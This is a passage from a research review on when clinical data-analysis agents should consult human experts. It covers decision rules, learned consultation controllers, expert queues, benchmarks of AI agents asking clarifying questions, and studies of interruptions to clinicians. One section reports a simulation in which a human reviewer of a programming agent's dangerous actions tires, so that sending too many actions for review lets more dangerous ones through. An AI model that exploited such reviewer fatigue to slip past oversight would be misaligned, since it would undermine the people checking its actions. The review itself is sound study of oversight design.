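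The measure counts only improvements, so an answer that changes a right choice to a wrong one scores the same as an answer that changes nothing. A team whose expert can make mistakes should subtract that harm separately.

Estimating this value from experience is also difficult because the agent finds out whether help would have improved its output only when it asks. If it wrongly believes that it handles drug tables well, it stops asking about them and never discovers the mistake. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore asks a small random share of the questions that fall below its threshold, which gives the agent evidence about choices it would otherwise make alone.

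The value of an expert's answer also depends on how the agent uses it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, describe a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts might be worse than none if used unchanged, but they become valuable once the user subtracts the usual error. Similarly, a clinician whose guesses of cohort size always run a third too high can still help an agent notice that a query has returned far too few patients. Montreuil and colleagues warn that the agent needs time to learn such corrections. If it judges the expert by early results, it may stop asking someone whose answers would soon have been worth requesting.

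### A price learned from the final result

The rule treats each choice separately, but a question early in a run changes what happens later. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a small controller that learns from the success or failure of whole tasks when to ask for advice. A cheaper model does the work, and at certain moments ARIA decides whether that model should consult an advisor. The advisor is a stronger language model, not a human, and the evidence comes mostly from software work and customer service.

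These moments come before each new step, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its work. ARIA describes the situation by three facts: how far the run has got (four categories), whether the latest output shows an error, shows none or doesn't exist yet (three), and whether the agent has already received advice (two). This gives 24 possible states, none of which relies on the agent's own confidence.

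After each training task, ARIA computes a score:

G = Y − λ × (c̄/Δ) × N

Y is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of consultations. The average cost of one consultation is c̄, and Δ is the average cost of consulting at every opportunity. The team sets λ, which is roughly the share of a solved task's score deducted for constant consultation. Suppose Δ is four times c̄ and λ is 0.10. Each consultation then lowers the score by 0.025, so a task solved with two consultations scores 0.95.

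ARIA scores each decision by the final result minus a penalty for every consultation from that point on. For each state, it averages the scores for "consult" and "stay silent" separately, then chooses the option with the higher average. No one has to estimate p, r or h, because the averages already reflect their combined effect.

On a benchmark of software repairs, the cheaper model alone solved 18 percent of tasks and the stronger model alone solved 62 percent. With ARIA, the pair solved 48 percent at a little under half the stronger model's cost, using 2.78 consultations per task. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.50 cut consultations to 1.55 and success to 29.3 percent. The savings, about a quarter of the cost, did not justify losing nearly two-fifths of the solved tasks. The figures for the higher λ are less certain because Sowietzki and colleagues estimated those policies from the original training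 runs instead of training each one afresh.

Timing mattered more than the amount of advice. Consulting at random moments, an average of 2.53 times per task, gave a 28 percent success rate. The best timing depended on the kind of work. In the software repairs, more than half of the consultations came just before delivery, while in customer service 82 percent came in the middle of the run. On a more varied set of terminal tasks, ARIA did no better than a fixed rule that consulted near the start and end and when progress stalled.

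An agent may also ignore the advice it receives. In 58 percent of the software repairs that still failed with ARIA, the main problem was that the working model had ignored relevant advice. In the basic rule, r is therefore the chance that the expert gives the right correction multiplied by the chance that the agent acts on it. Asking is less worthwhile when the agent tends to ignore advice, just as it is when the expert is inattentive.

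A clinical team would struggle to copy this method directly because a new clinical analysis has nothing comparable to the tests that establish within minutes whether a software task succeeded. The team could train the agent on finished studies with known results, like the eye study that Wu and colleagues used, and hope what it learns about when to ask carries over to new studies.

### Fewer questions as answers accumulate

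An agent shouldn't ask an expert the same question twice in slightly different words. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2025) describes when an agent can safely reuse earlier answers. The method represents each case as a point in space and groups the points by the expert's answer. It then draws each group's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points. If a new case falls inside a hull, the agent reuses that group's answer. If it falls outside all of them, the agent asks the expert and adds the point to the group for that answer.

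Suppose an expert is sorting first doses of the heart drug into "started on arrival" and "started later". She has put doses at 3 and 20 hours after admission in the first group, and doses at 40 and 90 hours in the second. A dose at 11 hours falls between two doses in the first group, so the agent doesn't need to ask. A dose at 30 hours falls between the two groups, and one at 100 hours is later than any she has sorted, so the agent asks about both.

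This method never makes a mistake if the expert is always right and the region for each answer is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Its questions also quickly become less frequent. With a single measurement, such as hours since admission, Réveillard and colleagues show that the expected number of questions is at most 2N × ln(T + 1), where N is the number of possible answers and T the number of cases. With two possible answers, that limit is about 28 questions for the first 1,000 cases and 37 for the first 10,000.

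The result depends on cases arriving at random from a stable source. If an opponent could choose the cases, each could fall in the remaining gap, and the agent would have to keep asking or keep risking mistakes. Moving to another hospital's records would also weaken the guarantee, because the new cases may differ from the old ones.

The problem is bigger with text. Software represents a written question by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the number of answered cases needed for the hulls to cover much of that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the cautious method would ask the expert almost every time. Réveillard and colleagues offer a bolder version that also guesses when a case lies outside every hull but much closer to one than to the others. This version can make mistakes, but it had the lowest total cost of the methods they compared on groups of similar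 questions from the website Quora.

An analysis agent can often do better than either version by asking the expert for the cutoff between "arrival" and "later", since one answer settles every case.

### Experts with a queue

The half hour in the worked example applies only if the analyst is free. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue for expert review. For each case, the system uses a language model's confidence in its answer to decide whether to accept the answer or send the case to the experts. Each wrong answer and each expert review carries a penalty, and each waiting case adds another penalty every round.

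The system should send a case to the expert when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the added loss from deferring it. The added loss includes the expert's fee and the extra waiting that the case causes, both for itself and for later cases. Each case added to the queue therefore raises the expected loss needed to justify sending the next one.

The experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts completed a review in 35 percent of rounds. If there were no waiting, the system should defer a case to an expert when the model's chance of being wrong exceeds 25 percent. With waiting, the formulas put the threshold for the last case at about 31 percent if the line is empty and about 65 percent if four cases are already in it. The thresholds for earlier cases are at least as high, because deferring a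 case can also delay later ones.

In a clinical analysis, much of the time lost to a question depends on what the agent can do while it waits. If the run stops until the analyst replies, it is delayed by the full wait. The agent can reduce that delay by continuing on a provisional answer, though it may have to redo work. When several agents share one biostatistician, each question can delay answers to the other agents, so a question that seems worthwhile for one analysis can still be a poor use of the biostatistician's time.

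### Attention that runs down

A long list of questions can also make the answers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a simulated reviewer who checks a programming agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions through the 25th request, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onward.

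Turan applied this model to 125 hand-labelled actions and varied how many the system sent for review. Sending too few let dangerous actions through unchecked, and sending too many wore out the reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of the actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when the system sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72 percent.

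Turan's model assumes that attention declines, an idea it credits to earlier work, and does not measure the decline in people. The high failure rates also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. The model is still useful because it shows that if attention does decline with each request, reviewing everything can be less safe than reviewing a well-chosen part.

By the same logic, c should include the time expected to be lost when a question lowers the analyst's r for later questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one more question lowers r from 0.80 to 0.78 for the next ten questions, each about a choice with p = 20 percent and L = 20 hours. The expected loss from those ten questions rises by 10 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.8 hours. This raises c from 0.5 to 1.3 hours and the threshold for asking the question from 5.5 to about 10 percent. A team would need to replace these guesses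 with measured values of c and r before relying on the result.

### Where the theory strains in clinical analysis

Every version of the rule needs a usable estimate of p, or enough feedback to learn one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If an analysis team knew that its agent was overconfident about cohort boundaries, it could set a lower threshold for asking about them than for asking about Kaplan-Meier estimates.

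Agreement between repeated answers is a common substitute for confidence, but it can fail badly on medical material. Saketos and colleagues had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The score was informative on mathematics problems, but on medical exam questions, accuracy barely changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed. Even then, the two models they highlight were right only 79 and 68 percent of the time. A system that treated the scores as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best system that learned from expert feedback. A mistake that the agent repeats in almost every run, like the strict inequality in the eye study, would also get a high confidence score.

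The loss L is even harder to know in advance. A wrong cutoff might change nothing or reverse the conclusion, and the full damage may emerge only after publication. Estimating L precisely matters less when it is large, since raising it from 20 to 200 hours lowers the careful analyst's threshold only from 5.5 to 2.7 percent. Treating a serious choice as trivial is more damaging, because setting L at two hours raises the threshold to 33 percent.

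An agent can learn something about L by running the analysis with both cutoffs. If the hazard ratio is the same, the question can probably wait. If it changes, the agent should ask the expert, but without showing them the two results.

Much of the theory also assumes that cases are drawn independently from a stable source, so errors on different cases are unrelated. But in an analysis, one decision applies to many patients. The wrong inequality in the eye study removed 184 eyes, and one correct answer would have restored them all. A question about a rule is therefore far more valuable than a question about a single patient, but a bad expert answer about a rule can also damage the whole cohort.

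A study may have thousands of patients but only about twenty choices worth a question, which leaves little data for learning when to ask. Saketos and colleagues ran their main comparisons over 100,000 cases. Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee also requires many cases. If the agent asks one in ten of the questions below its threshold and the team wants 95 percent certainty, the guarantee still provides no assurance after 100 cases in which help would have been useful. After 10,000 such cases, the main error term alone is about 19 percentage points. A single research group will therefore have to set its thresholds largely by judgment.

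Finally, using r and h assumes that there is a right answer and that the expert either knows it or doesn't. Réveillard and colleagues and Saketos and colleagues go further and assume that the expert is always right. But experts can disagree, as Ostropolets and colleagues' nine teams did about a cohort's entry rules. If two biostatisticians would give different answers about adjusting for kidney function, the value of r depends on which of them the agent asks and on who later decides what was correct. Asking still gives the team a record of who made the choice and why, but the team can't count the answer as a corrected error.

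When the agent asks the cardiologist what she wants to study, such as whether a return to hospital for a broken hip should count, her answer defines the study, so r is close to 1 and h is close to 0. With the invented costs, such a question is worth asking whenever the chance that the agent has misunderstood her is above 2.5 percent.

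## Do agents ask when they should?

A rule for when to ask only helps if the agent considers asking. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested this outside medicine. Their agents ran deepseek-v4-flash inside Claude Code and wrote input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. For eight tasks, the researchers deleted values from the written brief. The milder version left out 89 software and numerical settings, and the harsher one left out 184 values, including physical quantities, such as density, that an expert could infer. The agents could question a "supervisor", a second copy of deepseek-v4-flash that had the full brief.

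Agents consulted the supervisor in 2 of 64 trials. In half the trials, the agent was warned that each question took up the researcher's time and told to infer what it could. Agents consulted the supervisor once in the 32 trials with this warning and once in the 32 without it, so the warning doesn't explain why they rarely asked.

The agents searched the simulator's library of example files instead of asking the human, and copied values from similar cases. In one task, 15 of the 26 deleted values appeared in examples the agent could read. Ho and colleagues conclude that the library was an easier substitute for the human, so a test of whether agents ask has to control what else they can look up. They expect agents would ask more questions if the closest examples were hidden, but they haven't tested this.

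The substitute was imperfect. Agents with a crib sheet and a format checker produced files whose similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.921 with the full brief and about 0.83 with either shortened brief, although the 0.921 comes from a larger set of tasks. An analysis agent could take the same shortcut with a hospital's folder of old database queries. This would work well if an earlier study had settled the same question, but badly if the agent copied a definition of "started the drug" written for another purpose.

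Models can also request too little patient data. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 blood-cancer cases in three rounds, with test results available only on request. On average, the models obtained 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26 percent in the last, when the molecular results that guide treatment became available. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent overall. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though stronger models may be better at both requesting information and reasoning. In 66 percent of cases where the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, the final one was too. The study tested bedside reasoning, not data analysis, but an agent that stops looking once it has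 a plausible answer would be a problem in either.

### Decide, ask or defer

Most tests count both asking for a fact and deferring as "abstaining". *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) separated them in another bedside task, where a model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact about the patient, or defer to a clinician. The model saw each of 50 synthetic patients at four stages, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the facts in the record, which made 200 situations. It wasn't told how much was missing. If it chose to ask, it then saw a list of the remaining questions, picked one, received the answer from the record, and had to diagnose or defer.

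The three models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, and at least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked in 80 percent of the situations where it had a quarter of the facts, and in 50 percent of those where it had all the facts and there was nothing left to ask for. Gemini named a diagnosis in 92 percent of situations once it had three quarters of the facts. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the differences, but whether an agent asks an expert seems to depend heavily on which model the team uses.

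Yang and Wu repeated the test for Qwen only, with two options, diagnose or abstain. Qwen made 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With three options, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became deferrals or right answers, but 43 of the 105 right ones were lost. Qwen also made 15 right diagnoses in situations where it had abstained in the two-option test. The published rates imply totals of 78 right and 30 wrong diagnoses with three options, so 72 percent of Qwen's diagnoses were right, compared with 77 percent with two options.

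The options to ask or defer help only if the model uses them mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. Qwen gave up 44 percent of its wrong diagnoses and 41 percent of its right ones, which is close to what picking cases at random would have produced. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a right diagnosis that turned into an unanswerable question counts as lost, while a wrong one that did the same doesn't count as rescued. The totals also imply that 13 of the 14 rescues were deferrals and that the additional fact corrected a wrong diagnosis only once.

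Qwen's choice of question didn't help much either. In the 105 situations where it asked and a fact was available, Yang and Wu compared the fact it picked with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen named a diagnosis 68 percent of the time with its own pick and 57 percent with the random fact. It was right in 44 and 38 percent of the situations, a gap that could be chance, and the diagnoses it named were about equally accurate (65 and 67 percent). If the difference in willingness is real, getting the fact it picked made Qwen more willing to name a diagnosis but not clearly more reliable. No clinician took part in the study, and the data don't show which cases a model should have deferred.

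### Asking often and asking well

An agent that asks a lot may still ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on 74 web browser tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email. Simulated users worded each request in their own way and often left something out, and the agent could ask up to five questions. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B, Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Muse Glimmer 30B.

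Together they asked 609 questions. Only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated and 23 percent were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repetition was reasonable, because some users had asked to review the work before the agent submitted it, and in those cases agents mostly asked for confirmation.

GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15 percent were about an omission, compared with 42 percent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 65. DeepSeek therefore asked slightly more useful questions, roughly 27 to GPT-6 Astra's 24, with less than half as many interruptions, so judging these agents by how often they consulted people would favor the wrong one.

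Agents often failed to meet a requirement even after asking about it. On information-finding tasks, they asked about an omitted requirement in 33 cases and met it in 10 of them (30 percent). When the original wording stated those same requirements, agents met them 61 percent of the time.

Li, Cao and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the reworded requests, average task completion barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421, but each task took 9.5 more steps. On action tasks where the instruction was already complete, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. In all five new failures, the simulated user answered the unnecessary question with an invented constraint, such as a year that didn't match the website's data, and the agent followed it. A tired clinician who hastily answers an unnecessary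 question could likewise add a wrong constraint to a cohort definition.

### Gaps that don't stop the work

Only some kinds of missing information stop an agent. In *AM-BENCH* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions and compiling sales reports. They made one complete version of each task and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in 20,160 runs, using each model in four harnesses (the software that runs a model's tools and manages what it sees).

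With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0 percent of runs, and 76.5 percent of all runs both finished and respected the constraints. When the goal was missing, they finished only 13.8 percent. When a constraint was missing, they finished 77.5 percent, and every finished run broke the missing constraint. The researchers judged these runs against a rule the agents had never seen, so a very low compliance score was likely. But an agent could have asked before opening a restricted file.

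Agents seldom asked when they should have. Nobody answered their questions in this test, so the researchers estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. They estimated that answers would raise the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when a constraint was missing. Agents with full information succeed about three quarters of the time, so the smaller gain implies that agents missing a constraint asked a question of any kind in about one run in 25.

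These tasks were not clinical, but clinical studies have many constraints that people forget to mention. A hospital might exclude patients who have opted out of research, or a registry might forbid linking its records to another source. An agent that knows neither rule can still build a cohort that looks finished.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs, while those in the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. A hospital that can't retrain a commercial model may therefore be able to change how often the agent asks by changing the harness.

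Older models do much better in *ClarEval* (2026), where Li, Wu and Chang removed the goal or a technical premise from 750 programming problems, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. GPT-5-Coder spotted 66 percent of the missing premises in its first reply and recovered 95 percent over a whole conversation. The results probably differ because ClarEval scores the conversation itself, whereas an agent in AM-BENCH has tools to use and a job to finish. An analysis agent with an open database connection is in the same position as the AM-BENCH agent.

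ClarEval also measures efficiency, by averaging the turn in which the agent resolves each missing premise. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.5 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.4. Because the measure counts turns rather than questions, an agent that sends twelve questions in its first message can score better than one that asks two good questions in succession, even though the second would suit a busy biostatistician better.

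### Tests on hospital databases

The closest test to clinical data analysis is EHR-ChatQA, which Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Conversation to Query Execution*. Its 366 tasks use small public samples of two intensive care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. The researchers renamed all the tables and columns, because models had memorised the originals and could write queries without looking anything up.

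Each task starts with a vague request, and the agent has to find out what the user wants before it queries the database. "How many emergency patients are there?" could mean patients whose admission type was urgent or patients who came in through the emergency room, and only the user can say which. The agent can resolve other gaps itself, for example by discovering that the database lists the brand-name drug Lopressor as metoprolol tartrate. A good agent has to distinguish between the two kinds of gap, since asking a clinician what name a database uses for a drug wastes a question.

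OpenAI's o4-mini was right 81.3 percent of the time in the 286 tasks where the user gradually adds conditions, and 35.8 percent of the time in the 80 tasks where the user changes course depending on what the agent finds. o4-mini is a 2025 model, and current ones may do considerably better. The score covers the whole task, so a failure may come from a bad query rather than from the agent failing to ask a question.

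The simulated user in EHR-ChatQA has a goal but can't see the database, so it stands in for a clinician rather than a data analyst who could tell the agent which table is reliable. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) comes closer to simulating the analyst. Its annotators took database and software tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. The agent has a tool for asking a human, which returns a fact only if the question directly targets one of the gaps. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" returns nothing, although a real analyst might give a very useful answer to it.

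### The human in these tests

The tests differ in who answers the agent and in what a question costs it.

| Test | Who answers | Limit or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | deepseek-v4-flash, holding the full brief | No charge, but one set of instructions mentioned the researcher's time |
| Braitsch and colleagues | The case file | One item per turn, and too many wrong requests end the case |
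| Yang and Wu | The patient record | One question per situation, no charge |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the user | Five questions per task, no charge |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Nobody | The agent gets no reply |
| Li, Wu and Chang | A fixed script | Resolving a gap in a later turn lowers the efficiency score |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, playing the user | No charge |
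| *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* | A tool with a list of the missing facts | An off-target question returns nothing |

When these stand-ins answer at all, they answer immediately, and they answer the fortieth question as carefully as the first. Most of the scores would not fall if an agent asked three times as many questions as it needed, so a good score doesn't mean that a busy expert would put up with the agent.

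Simulated people can also be unreliable in ways that real ones are not. In PersonaCUABench, 78 percent of the simulated user's answers added details that the task didn't contain, and 9 percent contradicted the task. Li, Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark. The simulated customers had been wordier and more polite than the people, and had given more complete information at the start. Agents may therefore need to ask real clinicians more questions than these tests suggest, and may get less information in reply.

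### Training an agent on the value of an answer

An agent could learn when to ask by seeing what its questions achieve. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train it on pairs of outcomes. They stop a conversation at some point and let the agent finish the task several times in two ways, once the agent has put a particular question to a simulated user and without that question. The user's hidden goal is the same in both. The value of the question is the difference between the average scores:

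value = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

The value of a question is how much asking it raises the agent's average score. If an agent on the heart failure study averages 0.9 when it first asks which table shows the drugs that patients received, and 0.5 when it carries on alone, the question is worth 0.4. If it averages 0.9 either way, the question is worth nothing. CLEAT gives the example of a choice between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals something about the traveller but can't affect the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline can.

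A small added model, the controller, learns to predict this value from the conversation so far. As the agent works, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent learns how to use the answers from the same outcomes. Because the value of a question changes as the agent improves, the controller has to keep learning. When the researchers froze the controller early in training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

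Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it on everyday tasks, none of them clinical. Success on a travel-planning task rose from 26.7 to 63.7 percent, while the best alternative method reached 50.5 percent. Accuracy in judging whether a request needed clarification rose from 65.7 to 84.0 percent. The gain on airline customer service was smaller, from 23.8 to 35.0 percent, and a simpler method reached 33.3 percent.

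This is the only approach here that could expose an error the agent makes confidently every time, such as the strict inequality in the eye study, because the training compares results with and without asking and doesn't use the agent's confidence. If the agent always gets the boundary right when it asks and wrong when it doesn't, the training assigns the question a high value.

For that to work, the training score has to reflect the error. Losing 184 eyes barely moved the concordance or the main hazard ratio, so a score based on those numbers would give the agent almost no credit for asking the question. The score would have to compare the cohort itself with a correct one. CLEAT also chooses what to ask about from a fixed list, so the agent can't learn to ask about cutoff boundaries unless someone has put them on the list.

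### Confidence and disagreement as triggers

Confidence thresholds are simpler because they need no retraining. The agent, or a program around it, scores how ambiguous the request is or how unsure the model is about what the user wants, and asks when the score crosses a threshold. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two of these: CLAM, which scores ambiguity, and INTENT-SIM, which scores uncertainty about intent. Both used Qwen3-4B without further training, with thresholds tuned on separate data.

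CLAM raised success on the travel task from 26.7 to 46.2 percent but cut it from 49.1 to 20.3 percent on Telepathy, another task in the same collection. INTENT-SIM produced almost no gain on travel and a slight gain on Telepathy. A threshold that helps on one kind of task can evidently hurt on another, so a clinical team would need to test it on its own kind of study.

An agent that asks the expert only when its confidence falls below a threshold would not ask about a mistake it makes confidently. An ambiguity score has a slightly better chance of catching the mistake. If the statistical analysis plan doesn't say whether the cutoff value itself counts, a model reading the plan only for ambiguity might flag a gap that it would fill without hesitation while writing code. But the same model may well find only one reading in either task.

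Disagreement between runs is the other signal that is easy to collect. The team has the agent repeat the same analysis several times and asks an expert wherever the results differ. Lee and colleagues ran each EHR-ChatQA task five times, so their results suggest how often this could reveal a problem. On the tasks with gradually added conditions, o4-mini was right all five times in 57.7 percent of tasks and wrong all five times in 3.5 percent. In the other 38.8 percent, some runs were right and some wrong, so comparing the answers would have revealed a problem. The simulated user's wording changed from run to run, which probably caused some of the variation.

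On the harder tasks, where the user changes course, o4-mini got 33.8 percent of tasks wrong in all five runs. Comparing runs helps with those tasks only if the wrong answers differ, and in the eye study the same cohort error recurred.

Running a second model from another developer might break that agreement, because it may tend to make different choices, but the expert would then face more questions. Yang and Wu's three models chose different actions in more than two thirds of identical situations, and in 37 of the 50 where they had every available fact. If models differ that often about analytic choices too, the expert would have to settle many disagreements in which the first model was right.

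## What does an interruption cost?

Every extra question takes time from the expert. In the worked example of the rule for asking, this cost, c, was half an hour of a data analyst's time. Suppose she is checking scan records for another study when the agent asks about the drug tables. She might need ten minutes to answer and twenty to find her place again. The interruption might also cause her to make a mistake in the scan records and to read the agent's next question less carefully. Meanwhile, the run may sit idle. If she rejects the agent's choice, the agent also has to redo part of its work.

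None of the agent studies described so far measured how much such questions disrupt a clinician's work during data analysis, and we found no other study that did. The best figures on interrupted experts come from hospital wards and emergency departments, where staff were caring for patients and no agent was involved.

### Interrupted nurses and doctors

In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues observed 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 medications. The researchers compared their observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. At least one clinical error occurred in 25.3 percent of administrations with no interruptions and in 38.9 percent of those with three. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7 percent increase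 in clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 percent with no interruptions and 4.7 percent with four. Experience gave nurses no protection. The researchers describe interruptions as only one contributor to errors.

The estimate for doctors is larger and much less certain. For *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' notes then checked the 239 medication orders that 28 of them wrote. Clinical errors, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe for someone with Parkinson's disease, were 2.82 times as frequent when someone interrupted the doctor during prescribing. Errors of form, such as using an unapproved abbreviation, were barely more frequent (1.08 times). The researchers suggest that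 choosing a drug takes more thought than writing the order correctly, so an interruption disrupts it more.

However, the pharmacist found only 27 clinical errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.23 to 6.49. In the same analysis, doctors who had slept less than usual made clinical errors at 16 times the normal rate, which suggests that estimates based on so few errors can be unstable.

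These two studies imply very different values of c. Suppose the analyst's scan check contains 0.1 errors on average, and each takes ten hours to fix. If an interruption raises the error rate by 12.7 percent, it adds about eight minutes to c on average. If it multiplies the rate by 2.82, it adds about an hour and 50 minutes. For a mistake that would waste 20 hours, the careful analyst's threshold for asking rises from 5.5 percent to 6.3 percent in the first case and to about 17 percent in the second. Both calculations assume that the hospital figures apply to desk work and that the interruptions caused the errors.

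The time needed to resume a task is also hard to measure, because people don't always resume it. In *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* (2010), Westbrook's group observed emergency doctors who were interrupted 6.6 times an hour. The doctors appeared to spend less time on interrupted tasks, and they delayed returning to many of them or never returned. If an analyst never returns to her scan check, there is no resumption time to measure, even though the check is unfinished.

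People also tend to respond to interruptions immediately. In *Emergency Physician Use of Cognitive Strategies to Manage Interruptions*, 18 physicians switched to the interrupting task right away 75.4 percent of the time. Most of those interruptions came from colleagues in person, so a message on a screen may be easier to put off.

The study closest to an analyst's work is *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, which observed nurses using a computer. More interruptions were associated with more errors and near errors, though the nurses could correct 68 percent of the errors themselves. An analyst might also catch many of her own slips, but the errors that matter most in her work are those that give no sign that anything is wrong.

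### Did the interruptions cause the errors?

Observation alone can't show whether interruptions cause errors. A complicated dose takes longer to prepare, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the nurse more chances to make a mistake. The association in the 2010 study was independent of hospital and nurse characteristics, but the difficulty of a dose isn't one of those characteristics.

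Experiments can separate the two explanations, and their results are mixed. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, significantly more nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic made errors when they were interrupted. After the researchers introduced measures to protect the work, the share of interrupted nurses who made an error when checking the volume in a syringe fell from 89 to 58 percent.

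By contrast, *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that found no clear harm to diagnosis. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* tested the interrupting task rather than the interrupted one. Emergency physicians listening to a student present a patient had to check an ECG for signs of a heart attack, and switching tasks was not associated with their accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for agents that interrupt experts, because the quality of an expert's answer depends on how well she handles the interrupting task, but the simulation may have been too easy to reveal an effect.

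*Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* describes a randomised trial that tested "do not interrupt" vests on hospital wards. Interruptions affected 15 percent of observed medication administrations in the vest group and 21 percent in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between the groups had been wider before the vests were introduced. Since the vests didn't clearly reduce interruptions, the trial can't show whether fewer interruptions would have led to fewer errors.

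The review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* linked interruptions to higher workload, poorer situational awareness and delays. Only one of the studies it covered reported a link with task errors, and few tested why interruptions might do harm.

The causal evidence is therefore strongest for checking work with many steps. A data analyst matching scans to admissions, or a biostatistician reading code, is doing something closer to this than a cardiologist deciding whether a broken hip counts as a readmission. If the resemblance holds, an agent should be more reluctant to interrupt an analyst in the middle of a check than to ask a cardiologist for a quick judgment, but nobody appears to have tested this.

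### How would anyone know that attention had declined?

Hospital software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades, so it is a likely source of evidence on how quickly attention declines. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for measurements of alert fatigue. Clinicians with alert fatigue dismiss warnings because there are too many or because too few are relevant. Only one review defined fatigue in a way that could establish whether it was present, and it used the number of alerts as a substitute.

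Ten of the reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Appropriateness matters because a doctor who dismisses 90 percent of warnings may be exhausted, or those warnings may be useless. More selective alerts could help an exhausted doctor, but a clearer warning would help more if she has misjudged the danger of a particular drug combination.

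Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Researchers have yet to validate this measure. For an analysis agent, it would mean tracking over weeks of use how often the expert corrects a wrong choice (r in the rule for asking). Response rates and response times would be poor substitutes, since an analyst who answers "fine" to 40 questions within a minute of receiving them would look ideal on both. The review doesn't give a measured rate of decline to replace the one Turan's simulation assumed.

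### What a correction costs the run

An answer that overturns the agent's choice also creates rework, because some of the finished work is now wrong. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to redo only that part. The agent turns a clinician's request into a structured list of entry rules, including how they combine ("diabetes or hypertension") and how they relate in time. A program then converts the list into a graph of steps, each of which is a database query or a combination of earlier results.

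When the clinician types a correction, the language model writes only the change, such as a new age limit, and ordinary code merges it into the existing list. Each step in the graph has a fingerprint derived from its operation, its settings and the steps it depends on. If v is a step and its parents are the steps that supply its input, the program decides what to keep as follows:

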